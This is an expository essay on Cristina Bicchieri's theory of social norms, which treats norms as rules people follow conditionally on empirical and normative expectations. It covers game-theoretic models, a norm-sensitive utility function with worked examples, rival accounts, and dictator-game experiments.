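# Social norms and the inference of unstated expectations and values from context

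## What a social norm is and what it means to infer one

A social norm is an informal rule of conduct in a group, such as queuing in order of arrival or returning a favour. People seldom write these rules down, and they respond to violations with gossip or coolness rather than fines. Philosophers and social scientists still disagree about what norms are. In one of the best-known accounts, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people in a group prefer to follow, provided they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. Many of these preferences and beliefs go unspoken, so a newcomer has to infer them from the setting, from what people do and from how they react when someone breaks the rule.

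In an invented example, a newcomer joins an office team of eight. Under their contracts, the workday ends at half past five, but nobody leaves before the head of the team, who usually goes at about ten to seven. Nobody has ever mentioned this. After two weeks the newcomer has noticed the pattern and wonders what kind of pattern it is.

Staying late could be a shared habit, if most of the team take the same seven o'clock train and each would wait for it even in an empty building. It could be imitation, if people see the others at their desks and take that as the best available clue to when the day ends, but feel no obligation to stay. It could be a convention, if the team shares out the next day's work while the head is packing up, and any hour would do so long as everyone is there. If it is a social norm, people stay because the others stay and because they believe the others would think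 badly of them for leaving. Or each of the eight might independently believe that it is wrong to go home while their superior is still working, and would stay even if everyone else left at five.

All five explanations fit the same two weeks of evenings, but they differ on what would end the pattern and therefore on what the newcomer should do.

| What lies behind the conduct | What would end it | What the newcomer can sensibly do |
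|---|---|---|
| Shared habit | A better train | Leave when the work is done |
| Imitation | The sight of others going earlier | Leave when the work is done; someone may follow |
| Convention | Agreement on another time for sharing out the work | Stay for it, or ask to move it |
| Social norm | A change in what people expect of one another | Stay, or learn what leaving costs before trying it |
| Private conviction | A change of mind, person by person | Reckon with sincere disapproval, which pointing to other people's habits will not soften |

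A newcomer who mistakes a habit set by the train timetable for a social norm gives up an hour and twenty minutes a day unnecessarily. Dismissing a real norm as a habit of that kind damages the newcomer's reputation.

Observing child marriage also doesn't reveal why families practice it. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild* (2017), Bicchieri imagines two groups that marry off their daughters at puberty in identical-looking weddings. Both believe that young brides are safer and more valued, but only one also believes that its religion commands early marriage. Safe schools and payments for attendance might change the factual beliefs in both groups, but the religious group would still have an unconditional commitment to early marriage. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) lists twelve explanations that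 other researchers have offered for child marriage, including dowries that rise with the bride's age, a lack of schools, and fear for the family's reputation. If every family marries off its daughters only because it calculates that keeping them at home costs too much, the practice is uniform but has no norm behind it.

Conduct can also mislead because a norm may exist where nobody can be seen following it. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives the example of prohibitions such as the one on staring at strangers, where an observer sees only that people don't stare. She also cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and thereby put them in debt. On that description, they took great trouble to avoid being bound by a norm of reciprocity, which would make no sense unless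 the norm existed. Later fieldworkers disputed Turnbull's portrait of the Ik, but the argument holds as long as such a case is possible.

### The rule, the expectations and the values

"Inferring the norm" can mean several things. One is working out what the rule requires, of whom, and when. This includes whether it holds on Fridays or when the head is travelling, and whether it applies to a part-timer who has to collect a child. Someone who watches for two weeks can answer some of these questions, but only for the situations that come up in that time.

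It is harder to identify the expectations that sustain the rule. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do or will do, such as "they will all still be here at half past six". A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, such as "they think I should still be here". Because a normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs (a second-order belief), seeing that everyone is still at their desks is not enough to infer it. People may also hold it without being aware of it. Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which may become apparent only when something goes wrong. For example, someone who tells the truth without thinking about it may discover, on imagining a world of systematic liars, that the habit depended on others telling the truth too.

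A value here is what a person holds to be good or right regardless of what others do or expect. The newcomer's colleagues may admire long hours, or they may think them absurd and stay anyway. Their staying doesn't show which, because people can prefer an option without liking it. *Diagnosing Norms* defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, all things considered, and gives the example of a person who adores chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it, and so prefers vanilla. Someone watching that person order would correctly predict the choice of vanilla but wrongly infer that the person likes it more than chocolate. In the same sense, a parent prefers to strike a child if they do it because the neighbours do and would look down on a parent who did not.

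On Bicchieri's theory, a group's expectations can depart completely from its members' values. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes a group with two norms. Everyone believes that everyone else follows both norms and thinks people ought to. For one of the norms, the belief about what others think is false, since most members dislike the norm. They see others comply, have no reason to suspect that the others dislike it as much as they do, and keep quiet. Psychologists call this state pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view and wrongly believe that most others hold it. Bicchieri also reports a small real case of misjudged opinion. In the early 1970s, researchers in Oregon asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

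So the newcomer can learn rather little from the occupied desks about what anyone in the room thinks of long hours. If the newcomer asks a colleague for a personal opinion, an honest answer will reveal that colleague's own normative belief, but not whether the colleague would stay late even so, or show disapproval of someone who left. Bicchieri predicts that when a personal belief conflicts with a normative expectation, people will follow the expectation.

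### Games and equilibria

Bicchieri's theory takes its basic structure from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player in a game has a set of available strategies, and each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff, which represents how much that player likes the outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, though the outcome may still be bad for everyone.

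In a coordination game, the players mainly want to match one another. The standard example is driving. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another, and hardly anyone cares which side it is as long as everyone uses the same one. Once a population has settled on a side, expecting others to keep to it is reason enough for each driver to do the same.

Two flatmates who share a kitchen can face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can clean (cooperate) or not (defect). Each would most like the other to clean alone, followed by both cleaning, then neither cleaning, and finally cleaning alone. If the other cleans, not cleaning brings the best outcome instead of the second best. If the other doesn't, it brings the third best instead of the worst. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cleaned.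 Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the players' interests conflict, yet both could gain by cooperating.

Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation changes the flatmates' payoffs, and therefore the game they are playing. The table gives her ranking of the outcomes, with the first player's result listed first.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | The same situation under a norm |
|---|---|---|
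| Both cooperate | Second, Second | Best, Best |
| First cooperates, other defects | Worst, Best | Worst, Third |
| First defects, other cooperates | Best, Worst | Third, Worst |
| Both defect | Third, Third | Second, Second |

The important change is in the third row, where exploiting a cooperator drops from the best outcome to the third best because it brings reproach or a bad conscience. Cooperating is now the best reply to cooperation, and defecting is still the best reply to defection, so the new game has two equilibria. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. A player who stops expecting cooperation goes back to playing the old game.

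One way to tell a norm from a convention is by who is worse off when someone breaks it. A person who breaks a convention, for example by bowing where everyone else shakes hands, suffers the awkwardness alone, so the others have little reason to punish it. Breaking a norm leaves the people who keep it worse off, which is why they use sanctions, meaning any reaction that rewards following a rule or penalises breaking it.

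Not every social norm begins as a solution to a dilemma. Bicchieri's own counterexample is honour killing, which is very costly even to the families who carry it out and provides no evident collective good. Once such a norm is in place, it also has two equilibria, one where everyone follows it and one where nobody does, and the group may be stuck in the worse one. The office could be stuck in the same way, on a far smaller scale, if all eight people stay at their desks until ten to seven because the others do, though they would all rather be at home.

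However, game theory does not answer the newcomer's question. Payoffs can show that leaving early makes someone worse off, but not whether this is because they miss a meeting or because they earn a colleague's contempt. Bicchieri concedes this, and she adds the two kinds of expectation to the theory for that reason.

### Prior and posterior probability

A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses therefore doesn't favour either over the other.

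In the office, a fifteenth evening on which everyone stays makes the newcomer surer that there is a pattern, but it does almost nothing to separate the five explanations, because all five made it nearly certain. Suppose the railway adds a convenient train at six and everybody still stays until ten to seven. That would be surprising only if the trains were the reason, so the shared habit becomes less probable and the other four explanations become more probable, in the same proportions to one another as before. To separate those four, the newcomer needs evidence that is more likely under some of them than others.

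The inference also depends on the observer's prior, so two people can reason well from the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Someone from a firm where leaving first was frowned upon will start by suspecting a norm, and may still suspect one after watching the same evenings that persuade a colleague from a more relaxed firm that train times alone explain when people leave.

### Where the theory comes from

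Neither internalised values nor fear of punishment fully explains why people follow social norms. In the mid-twentieth century, the sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that people absorb their society's values from childhood and then follow its norms out of an inner need. If he were right, inference would be easy, since conduct would be a good guide to what people value. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that norms sometimes change quickly, that strangers can form new ones in a short time, and that studies often find little relation between people's normative beliefs and what they do. A rival tradition held that people conform to avoid punishment, yet they often conform even when they are anonymous and very unlikely to be caught.

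The approach through expectations developed alongside these. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how expectations can produce the behaviour that confirms them. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), analysed a convention as a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem and that people follow because they expect others to. Edna Ullmann-Margalit extended the game-theoretic treatment in 1977 to norms that resolve situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In psychology, Robert Cialdini and colleagues in 1990 distinguished descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what most people approve or disapprove of. Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for a pattern that people prefer to follow because they expect others to.

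*The Grammar of Society* combined these strands and tested the result mainly against laboratory experiments. *Norms in the Wild* applied the theory in the field, after Bicchieri had worked with UNICEF on practices such as child marriage and female genital cutting. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called the 2006 account powerful and well received, and thought its great strength was that it helps distinguish how different mixes of expectations lead a group to follow a rule or not. Bicchieri offers it as a rational reconstruction, a precise concept that yields testable predictions. She thinks people often follow norms automatically, and does not claim that they deliberate in the theory's terms.

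In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless argues that it is a mistake to define norms by individuals' attitudes, because doing so treats the attitudes as more basic than the norms. The theory is his main example of this mistake. In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, Kelly and Davis discuss the theory alongside an approach that starts from the evolved psychological mechanisms by which people acquire and transmit norms.

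The disagreement that matters most for inference is between Bicchieri and *Explaining Norms* (2013), by Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Explaining Norms* counts a principle as a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of the members really hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. Suppose the eight people in the office all privately detest staying late, but each believes that the other seven approve of it. Bicchieri would call that a social norm. Read literally, the definition in *Explaining Norms* would exclude it, because nobody holds the supporting attitudes. A newcomer who only wants to stay out of trouble does not need to settle this dispute, but one who wants to know what the colleagues care about needs evidence about each person's own view, whichever definition is used.

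## Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

Bicchieri's definition leaves out people's values. It concerns only what they believe about one another and what they would prefer given those beliefs. She sets it out in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. Take a rule, a population, and a type of situation with the structure of a mixed-motive game. The rule is a social norm in that population if a sufficiently large part of it consists of people who meet two conditions:

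1. *Contingency.* The person knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
2. *Conditional preference.* The person prefers to follow the rule in such situations, provided that they hold a belief of type (a) and one of type (b) or (b′):
   - (a) *Empirical expectations:* a sufficiently large part of the population follows the rule.
   - (b) *Normative expectations:* a sufficiently large part of the population expects them to follow it.
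   - (b′) *Normative expectations with sanctions:* a sufficiently large part of the population expects them to follow it, would prefer them to, and may sanction what they do.

The contingency condition ties a norm to a kind of situation. A norm of revenge usually applies only to the victim's kin, and it lapses if the death was an accident. People who feel obliged to reciprocate gifts don't feel obliged to reciprocate a bribe. Nobody would allocate donor organs by the rules for allocating places on a doctoral programme. People can therefore try to escape a norm by disputing what kind of situation they are in, for example by calling an unwelcome favour a bribe.

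People usually form an empirical expectation by watching others follow the rule for a long time. When the conduct is private, they have to infer it from its visible consequences, which can mislead them. Bicchieri's example is a norm against sex before marriage. If couples take precautions, there are few teenage pregnancies, and everyone may go on believing that most people abstain long after many have stopped. She guesses that norms about private conduct may outlast others for this reason, and then collapse quickly once people learn how often they are broken.

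The "ought" in a normative expectation states an obligation, and Bicchieri distinguishes it from another use of the word. "Drivers ought to keep right" may only mean that they risk their lives if they don't, but "whoever cuts the cake ought to cut equal pieces" usually means that the cutter owes this to the others. People can follow the rule without believing in the obligation themselves. Bicchieri suggests that many Muslim women may dislike wearing a veil and not think they have a duty to. But if each believes that enough people think she ought to wear one, all of them will, and each may take the others' veils as evidence of religious conviction.

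Clauses (b) and (b′) allow for differences between people. Some people will follow a rule once they believe that others think they ought to, while some also need the prospect of praise or blame. Clause (b′) requires only a belief that others may react, so a norm can persist in a group where nobody has ever punished anyone. People who need the prospect of praise or blame will break the rule when they can hide it, so a norm can have strong public support even when many people break it in private.

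Someone can hold all of these beliefs and still not want to follow the rule. The person cutting the cake may know the rule of equal shares, expect others to follow it, know that others expect the same of them, and still take the largest piece when nobody is looking. The definition therefore also requires a preference for following the rule, which Bicchieri expresses as a counterfactual. The person would no longer want to follow the rule if they came to believe that others did not follow it or did not expect them to.

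Bicchieri doesn't give a number for "sufficiently large". She would expect everyone in a small group with its own norm to have the conditional preference, and nearly everyone when a norm is well entrenched, but the share could be much smaller for a new or unimportant norm. Each person also has their own threshold for how many others must conform. In the office, one colleague might stay only if all seven others do, and another as long as four do. If someone starts leaving at six, the first colleague will soon do the same, but the second will still stay. Without a set cut-off, two observers could know all of this and still disagree about whether the office has a norm.

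### Norms that nobody follows

Bicchieri distinguishes a rule's conditional followers, who would prefer to follow it if they had the right expectations, from its followers, who have those expectations and so prefer to follow it. A norm exists if the rule has enough conditional followers, but people follow it only if enough of those conditional followers have the expectations.

On Bicchieri's definition, a social norm can exist even when nobody follows it. Suppose the residents of a block of flats would each take a turn at cleaning the stairs if they believed the others did and thought everyone should. Each believes the others have given up, so the stairs are filthy, but the block still has a norm of cleaning them. The block next door has equally dirty stairs but no such norm, because its residents wouldn't clean them whatever their neighbours did. A visitor couldn't tell the two blocks apart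 by looking, but credible news that most residents had started cleaning again, and thought everyone should, would change what people did only in the first block.

Her wording is not always consistent on this point. In the introduction to the same chapter, Bicchieri writes that a norm exists only if enough people expect that others are following it, which would rule out the first block. The formal definition doesn't require this, and she says explicitly in her commentary on it that a norm can exist while nobody follows it. In a later restatement, *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) write that a norm exists and a group follows it if the conditions hold and the members' beliefs are correct. Read literally, this would exclude the veil in a society where most women privately dislike it, because each of them is wrong about what the others think. The 2006 definition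 can cover pluralistic ignorance only because it requires people to hold the beliefs but doesn't require the beliefs to be correct.

### Habits, moral rules, descriptive norms and conventions

The counterfactual also separates social norms from other rules. We ask whether a person would still follow the rule if others stopped following it, and whether they would if others no longer thought the person should.

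| Kind of rule | Example | If others stopped | If others no longer thought one ought to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter | Carries on | Carries on |
| Moral rule | Not killing people one dislikes | Carries on | Carries on |
| Descriptive norm | Wearing a miniskirt because it is in fashion | Stops | Carries on |
| Convention | Using the hand signals of a trading floor | Stops | Carries on |
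| Social norm | Returning favours | Stops | Stops |

People in Pittsburgh expect one another to wear coats in January, and someone without one would puzzle them. These expectations are correct, but they don't influence anyone's decision, because each person wears a coat to keep warm. So expectations alone don't make a behavior a social norm; people's preference for following it must also depend on those expectations.

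The two questions have the same answers for moral rules as for habits. Bicchieri says that she would feel repugnance at taking a life even in a state of nature without rules or rights, and that other people's obedience is not a good reason for her own. Moral rules differ from habits in the kind of reasons behind them and in how people feel about breaking them. She concedes that the commitment can fail. Testimonies of concentration camp survivors and recollections of SS officers show that people came to accept killing when everyone around them did it, so "unconditional" has to mean unconditional under normal circumstances.

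Bicchieri holds that whether a rule is moral or a social norm depends on people's attitude to it, not on its subject. David Hume thought that the obligation to be just depends on others being just too, so Bicchieri's classification makes his rules of justice social norms, however important they are. Two neighbours who both return favours may therefore be following different kinds of rule, if one would continue in a town where nobody else did and the other would stop.

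The test doesn't separate descriptive norms from conventions either, so Bicchieri uses game theory to distinguish them. A woman who bought a miniskirt in the 1960s to be fashionable wanted to match the trendsetters, but the trendsetters didn't care whether she did. With a convention, everyone has a stake in matching. Any trader who abandoned the hand signals alone would lose business, so the convention is a strict Nash equilibrium, in which a player who switches alone always ends up worse off. Unlike a convention, a descriptive norm can also exist without being followed. "Walk on the left" and "walk on the right" both count as descriptive norms among people who would do either if they expected others to. This implies, slightly oddly, that a population has countless descriptive norms that nobody has ever noticed.

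The same practice can belong in different rows for different groups. In a firm, dressing down on Fridays may be a fashion that staff can ignore, while members of a Los Angeles gang may punish anyone who departs from its dress code. A practice can also change over time. Traffic rules are a convention that solves a coordination problem, but they become a social norm because a reckless driver endangers other people, who blame him as well as fear him. Rules of etiquette can also become social norms by acquiring a social meaning. In the thirteenth century, people excused a peasant who slurped from the dish but would have despised a nobleman who did so, because table manners had come to mark his class.

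### Three reasons for conforming

People with the same expectations and conditional preference may have different reasons for that preference. Some fear what others will do if they break the rule. Some want to please people who would like them to follow it. Others accept the expectation as legitimate, which means they think others are right to have it and they would owe a justification, if only to themselves, for not meeting it. They also accept that others may fairly reproach them for breaking the rule, whereas someone who conforms out of fear knows only that a reproach is likely.

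Fear and the wish to please give people a reason to conform only if others might find out what they did. Neither motive applies when nobody can trace a choice to the person who made it and its effects are too small to notice. Bicchieri concludes that a norm can survive among anonymous strangers only if enough people accept its expectations as legitimate.

Bicchieri answers the objection that guilt would make people comply even when nobody is watching by arguing that guilt depends on whether they see others' expectations as legitimate. She imagines a man whom others have lied to so often that he expects more lies, and who learns that they still expect the truth from him. He would probably find this unreasonable and lie without guilt. Resentment works similarly. It is irrational to resent a computer for breaking down, but reasonable to resent a seller who should have known it was defective.

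A person's reasons can also change while their behavior stays the same. A smoker who at first avoids smoking in public for fear of being reprimanded may come to see the point of the rule and follow it even when alone in a public place.

### The utility function and a worked example

In the appendix to the chapter, Bicchieri turns the theory into a formula. It gives the utility of player i when the players choose the combination of strategies s, and Bicchieri and Sontuoso restate it as follows:

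Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max max { πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0 }

The first term, πᵢ(s), is the player's material payoff. Norm sensitivity, kᵢ, is zero or more and measures how much the player minds a breach. Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is the strategy that the norm prescribes for player j when the others play s₋ⱼ, so the expression in braces is what another player, m, loses because j did something else. The first maximum runs over the cases in which the norm prescribes something for j, and the second over all players other than j. The utility is therefore the material payoff minus kᵢ times the largest loss that a breach causes to anyone other than the person who committed it.

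The appendix applies this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a norm of cooperating with someone who cooperates. Nobody breaks the norm if both players cooperate, and nobody breaks it if both defect, since it prescribes nothing towards a defector. If one player defects against a cooperator, the cooperator receives 0 instead of 2. With k = 2 for both players, this loss of 2 gives each a penalty of 2 × 2 = 4, which lowers the defector's utility from 4 to 0 and the cooperator's from 0 to −4.

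| | Material payoffs | Utilities with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First cooperates, other defects | 0, 4 | −4, 0 |
| First defects, other cooperates | 4, 0 | 0, −4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The right-hand column is a coordination game, since the best reply to cooperation is now to cooperate (2 rather than 0) and the best reply to defection is to defect (1 rather than −4). The game changes when k is greater than 1, because 4 − 2k is then less than 2. In general, k has to exceed the cheat's gain divided by the victim's loss, both of which are 2 here.

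The first player's utilities also distinguish a norm follower from a benevolent person. The norm follower would rather cheat (0) than be cheated (−4), while Bicchieri's benevolent person would rather be cheated than cheat. She proposes testing for this difference by telling a player that the other player will have to make the opposite choice. A benevolent person should then cooperate, if the loss isn't too large, but someone who merely follows the norm has no reason to.

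A player with k = 2 still has to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger. Let p be the probability that the stranger is a norm follower, and assume that norm followers cooperate and everyone else defects. The expected utilities are:

- Cooperating: 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4
- Defecting: 0p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − p

Cooperating is better when 6p − 4 is greater than 1 − p, so p has to be more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In the appendix, Bicchieri puts the threshold at 1/2, which is too low for these payoffs. At p = 0.6, for example, cooperating gives −0.4 and defecting gives 0.4.

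For any k above 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of (2k + 1)/(4k − 1). This is 80 per cent for k = 1.5, about 58 per cent for k = 5 and about 54 per cent for k = 10. It approaches 1/2 as k grows but never reaches it. Even somebody who cares enormously about the norm will not cooperate on a slim chance, because k multiplies the pain of being wronged as well as the pain of wronging someone. If the formula penalised only the player who breaks the norm, the threshold would be 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for k = 2 and falls towards zero as k grows. In this game, much of the caution of Bicchieri's norm followers comes from how much they mind being cheated.

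It is also too optimistic to assume that norm followers always cooperate. A norm follower who doubts that the other player will cooperate will defect, so p should be the probability that the other player cooperates. If four in five people are norm followers but half of those are too doubtful to cooperate, only 40 per cent of people will cooperate, and a confident norm follower who knew this would defect too. The norm would still exist in that population, even though hardly anyone would follow it.

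The formula has no term for normative expectations. It applies to people who already meet the conditions of the definition, and k doesn't distinguish those who feel obliged from those who are afraid. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a later version in which the norm matters to a player only if that player believes every other player will follow some rule. The penalty in that version depends on how much less the others receive than they initially expected.

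They also contrast both versions with economic models of fairness, in which people have a stable dislike of, say, unequal payoffs. In those models, the theorist decides in advance what counts as fair. In Bicchieri's account, what counts as fair depends on the group and the situation, so an observer has to find it out.

### What "expects" means

In ordinary English, "they expect me to come" can be a prediction or a demand. Clause (b) uses "expects" without an "ought", so it could mean either. *Review of Cristina Bicchieri's Norms in the wild* (Guala, 2017) compares three versions of the definition on this point. Bicchieri's 1993 definition included only people's preference for conforming if others do and their belief that others do. It was reductive, meaning that it explained norms without normative terms. In 2006, she wrote that the belief in clause (b) might be a prediction based on one's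 past conduct or a belief that others think one has an obligation, although a page earlier she had reserved "normative expectations" for obligations. In *Norms in the Wild*, she makes the "ought" explicit by defining a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that most people in their reference group follow it and that most believe they ought to.

Whether "expect" means predict or demand matters because a prediction is too weak to separate social norms from conventions. Traders on an exchange floor correctly believe that the others predict they will use the hand signals. If that belief were enough for a normative expectation, only the requirement of a mixed-motive game would keep the signals from being a social norm, and the definition in *Norms in the Wild* doesn't mention games. Bicchieri and Sontuoso keep the mixed-motive requirement and also put "ought" into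 the clause. Bicchieri's later work therefore settles on the demand, which is also the sensible way to read the 2006 definition.

Guala points out a drawback, which is that the definition now relies on normative beliefs without explaining what they are. He doesn't think this makes it circular, since it explains a group's norms through individuals' beliefs. One could explain a normative expectation as a prediction combined with a readiness to punish, or as a set of tendencies, such as praising people, reproaching them and getting annoyed.

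In Guala's view, the second option would bring Bicchieri close to her main rivals, Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood. They define norms as clusters of normative attitudes that people actually hold. Guala notes that they aim several of their arguments at her theory and that he knows of no reply from her. The two definitions give different results for the office where everyone privately detests staying late, and for some rules that everyone sincerely supports. If everyone disapproves of cruelty to animals, knows that the others do too, and would avoid it whatever the others did, the rule against it is a norm under the rivals' definition, but Bicchieri would call it a shared moral rule.

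Bicchieri's definition better predicts conduct in the office, since people act on their beliefs about others even when those beliefs are wrong. The rival definition fits the common thought that a norm has to express somebody's real disapproval. An advocate of Bicchieri's view can answer that reactions to a breach may look just like real disapproval, because people who privately reject the rule may still reproach others to avoid standing out.

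Guala also finds it odd to make John's preference depend on his belief about what Jane will do, when he surely cares about what she actually does. The utilities in the appendix already fit Guala's view, since they depend on what the other player does, and beliefs enter only through the probability p. The verbal definition combines utilities and beliefs, which is harmless for predicting conduct because John has to act on his beliefs either way.

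### Norms followed for their own sake

Guala thinks that Bicchieri leaves largely unexplained why anyone would do something merely because others believe they ought to, except where people fear sanctions. A possible explanation is that people have an innate aversion to disappointing others, and the economist Robert Sugden assumed something like it in his analysis of conventions. Bicchieri rejects this as a general explanation because people care less about the expectations of strangers than about those of friends and family, and norms are most needed among strangers. Her own explanation is that people regard others' expectations as legitimate. This gives the person's own judgement a role in a theory that had seemed to leave it out, but that judgement still depends on what others do. The man among liars, for example, thinks that they have no right to the truth from him because they don't tell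 it themselves.

Kelly and Davis raise a related objection from psychology. They say that once people have acquired a rule through the evolved mechanisms for learning norms, they are intrinsically motivated to follow it and to punish those who break it. Such a norm is social because people learn it from others. Kelly and Davis argue that Bicchieri mistakenly treats this motivation as special to moral norms, when it is a feature of norms in general. They think rules of etiquette, language, logic and religion can all motivate people in this way, and that what she calls social norms are only an important subset of norms.

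Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate a person's reason for following a rule from the conditions under which they would follow it. Kelly and Davis themselves distinguish intrinsic motivation from unconditional compliance. A person can value reciprocity for its own sake and still give it up where everyone exploits it, and Bicchieri describes such people.

Following a rule in private doesn't show that a person would follow it regardless of what others do or think. Bicchieri remarks that people today tend not to blow their noses in the tablecloth even when they dine alone, because it would feel demeaning. But people who dine alone still believe that others don't do it and think that nobody should, so their preference may still be conditional. To find out, we would have to know what they would do after moving to a country where everyone used the tablecloth. If many would still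 refrain, Kelly and Davis are right that her definition excludes a rule that most people would call a social norm. They accept her account of the cases it does cover, so they mainly dispute how much of social life those cases make up. Guala raises a similar doubt about everyday conformity, most of which he takes to be automatic.

### Whether a norm is an equilibrium

In *Social norms as choreography*, the economist Gintis (2010) credits Bicchieri, among others, with the idea that a norm selects one of several Nash equilibria, but he thinks that most norms work differently. Suppose that two cars meet at a crossroads without signals, and that the only equilibrium is for both to stop. If traffic lights are added, each driver's best choice is to obey the signal as long as the other driver does too. This outcome is called a correlated equilibrium, and it is not a Nash equilibrium of the original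 game, which had no signals. Gintis thinks of a norm as a choreographer that supplies the signals.

His account of property shows how much people can gain from a signal. Two people want the same piece of land, and each can either fight for it or back down if the other fights. Suppose the land is worth 4 and an injury is worth −6. If they have no way of telling their positions apart, then in the only symmetric equilibrium each fights with probability 4/6 and gets 2/3 on average. If they instead use the order of arrival as a signal, so that whoever arrived first fights and the other backs down, nobody is injured. Each then gets 2 on average if they are equally likely to arrive first.

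In support of his approach, Gintis argues that rational players reach a Nash equilibrium only under demanding conditions, whereas they can reach a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same prior probabilities. He thinks a shared culture supplies these. Bicchieri had conceded something similar in 2006, when she called the equilibrium account of norms and conventions "inescapably static and epistemically inadequate". She wanted to add an account of how people recognise a pattern and come to expect it to continue.

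Gintis also claims that treating norms as Nash equilibria cannot explain why people make sacrifices to follow them when nobody is looking. This objection is weaker against Bicchieri than against theorists who leave people's preferences unchanged. In her account, the norm is an equilibrium only of the transformed game, in which breaking the norm itself lowers a person's utility, and people who accept the expectation as legitimate don't need to be watched to follow it. A signal could not solve the original Prisoner's Dilemma either, because defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the signal. Gintis himself holds that when the choreographer's information is incomplete, a norm works only if people are disposed to follow it at some personal sacrifice. Both accounts therefore require people to care about more than their material payoffs.

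In *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior*, Bicchieri (2010) responded to four commentators on her book: Gintis, the philosopher Shaun Nichols, and the co-authors Brian Skyrms and Kevin Zollman. She discussed how social norms relate to personal ones, how game theory should represent norms, and what models of how norms emerge should explain about how normative expectations form. This last question was still open a decade later, when Bicchieri and Sontuoso called for more research on where normative expectations come from. They suggest that people often come to see a practice as right simply because it has lasted a long time, even if it began by chance.

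## Experiments on whether conformity depends on expectations

If people follow a norm because of what they expect of others, then changing their expectations should change what they do, even when the payoffs stay the same. Someone who only wants money, or who has a fixed dislike of unequal outcomes, should act the same either way. Researchers often test this with a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and may give any part of it to a second player, who has no say and can't retaliate. The choices of earlier dictators don't affect what anyone earns now. Bicchieri's definition strictly applies to mixed-motive games, and only one player has a choice here, but the two players' interests do conflict.

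Her utility function makes the prediction more exact. Suppose the dictator has $10 and the norm is to give half. A dictator who gives x dollars, up to five, keeps 10 − x and gives 5 − x less than the norm prescribes, so their utility is 10 − x − k(5 − x). Each extra dollar given reduces the money kept by 1 and the penalty for violating the norm by k, so people with k above 1 give $5 and people with k below 1 give nothing. Without the expectations that make the norm apply, there is no penalty and everyone gives nothing. News about other people should therefore change the behavior only of those with k above 1.

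### What others do and what others approve of

In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) tried to change dictators' expectations directly. They told one group that most participants in an earlier session had made a generous offer, and another that most had made a selfish one. They told a third group that most earlier participants thought dictators should be generous, and a fourth that most thought dictators should be selfish. Further groups received both kinds of information. According to Bicchieri and Sontuoso, both kinds significantly changed what dictators expected and what they gave, as long as the messages didn't conflict. When the messages did conflict, only the information about what earlier participants had done affected giving.

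The theory predicts half of this result. Dictators who hear that most people were selfish, but that most think one should be generous, lack the empirical expectation that others will be generous, so they have no reason to follow a norm of generosity. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) make the same point in *Nudging with Care* about two communities that disapprove of bribery equally strongly. If bribery is rare in one and common in the other, people in the second will probably pay more bribes, even though they know that others disapprove.

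The opposite conflict is harder for the theory to explain. Dictators who hear that most people were generous, but that most think one should be selfish, lack the normative expectation, so they shouldn't follow a norm of generosity either. If their choices still depend only on what others did, they are acting more like people who follow what Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm. Bicchieri and Dimant point out that people who learn that a behavior is common often infer that others approve of it, which might supply the missing expectation, but these dictators had just heard the opposite. They may have doubted that both statements were true, or taken "one should be selfish" to mean only that nobody would blame them for it.

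These results also don't show that other people's opinions have no effect. In an early version of the paper, Bicchieri and Xiao (2007) reported that when the two expectations conflicted, dictators' beliefs about others' opinions had no significant impact on their decisions. The abstract of a later version, *Do the Right Thing*, adds that this holds after controlling for empirical expectations. A dictator who hears that most people favor generosity may start to expect more generosity, and give more for that reason. Controlling for empirical expectations removes this indirect effect, so the finding is only that opinions had no detectable influence beyond their effect on what dictators expected others to do.

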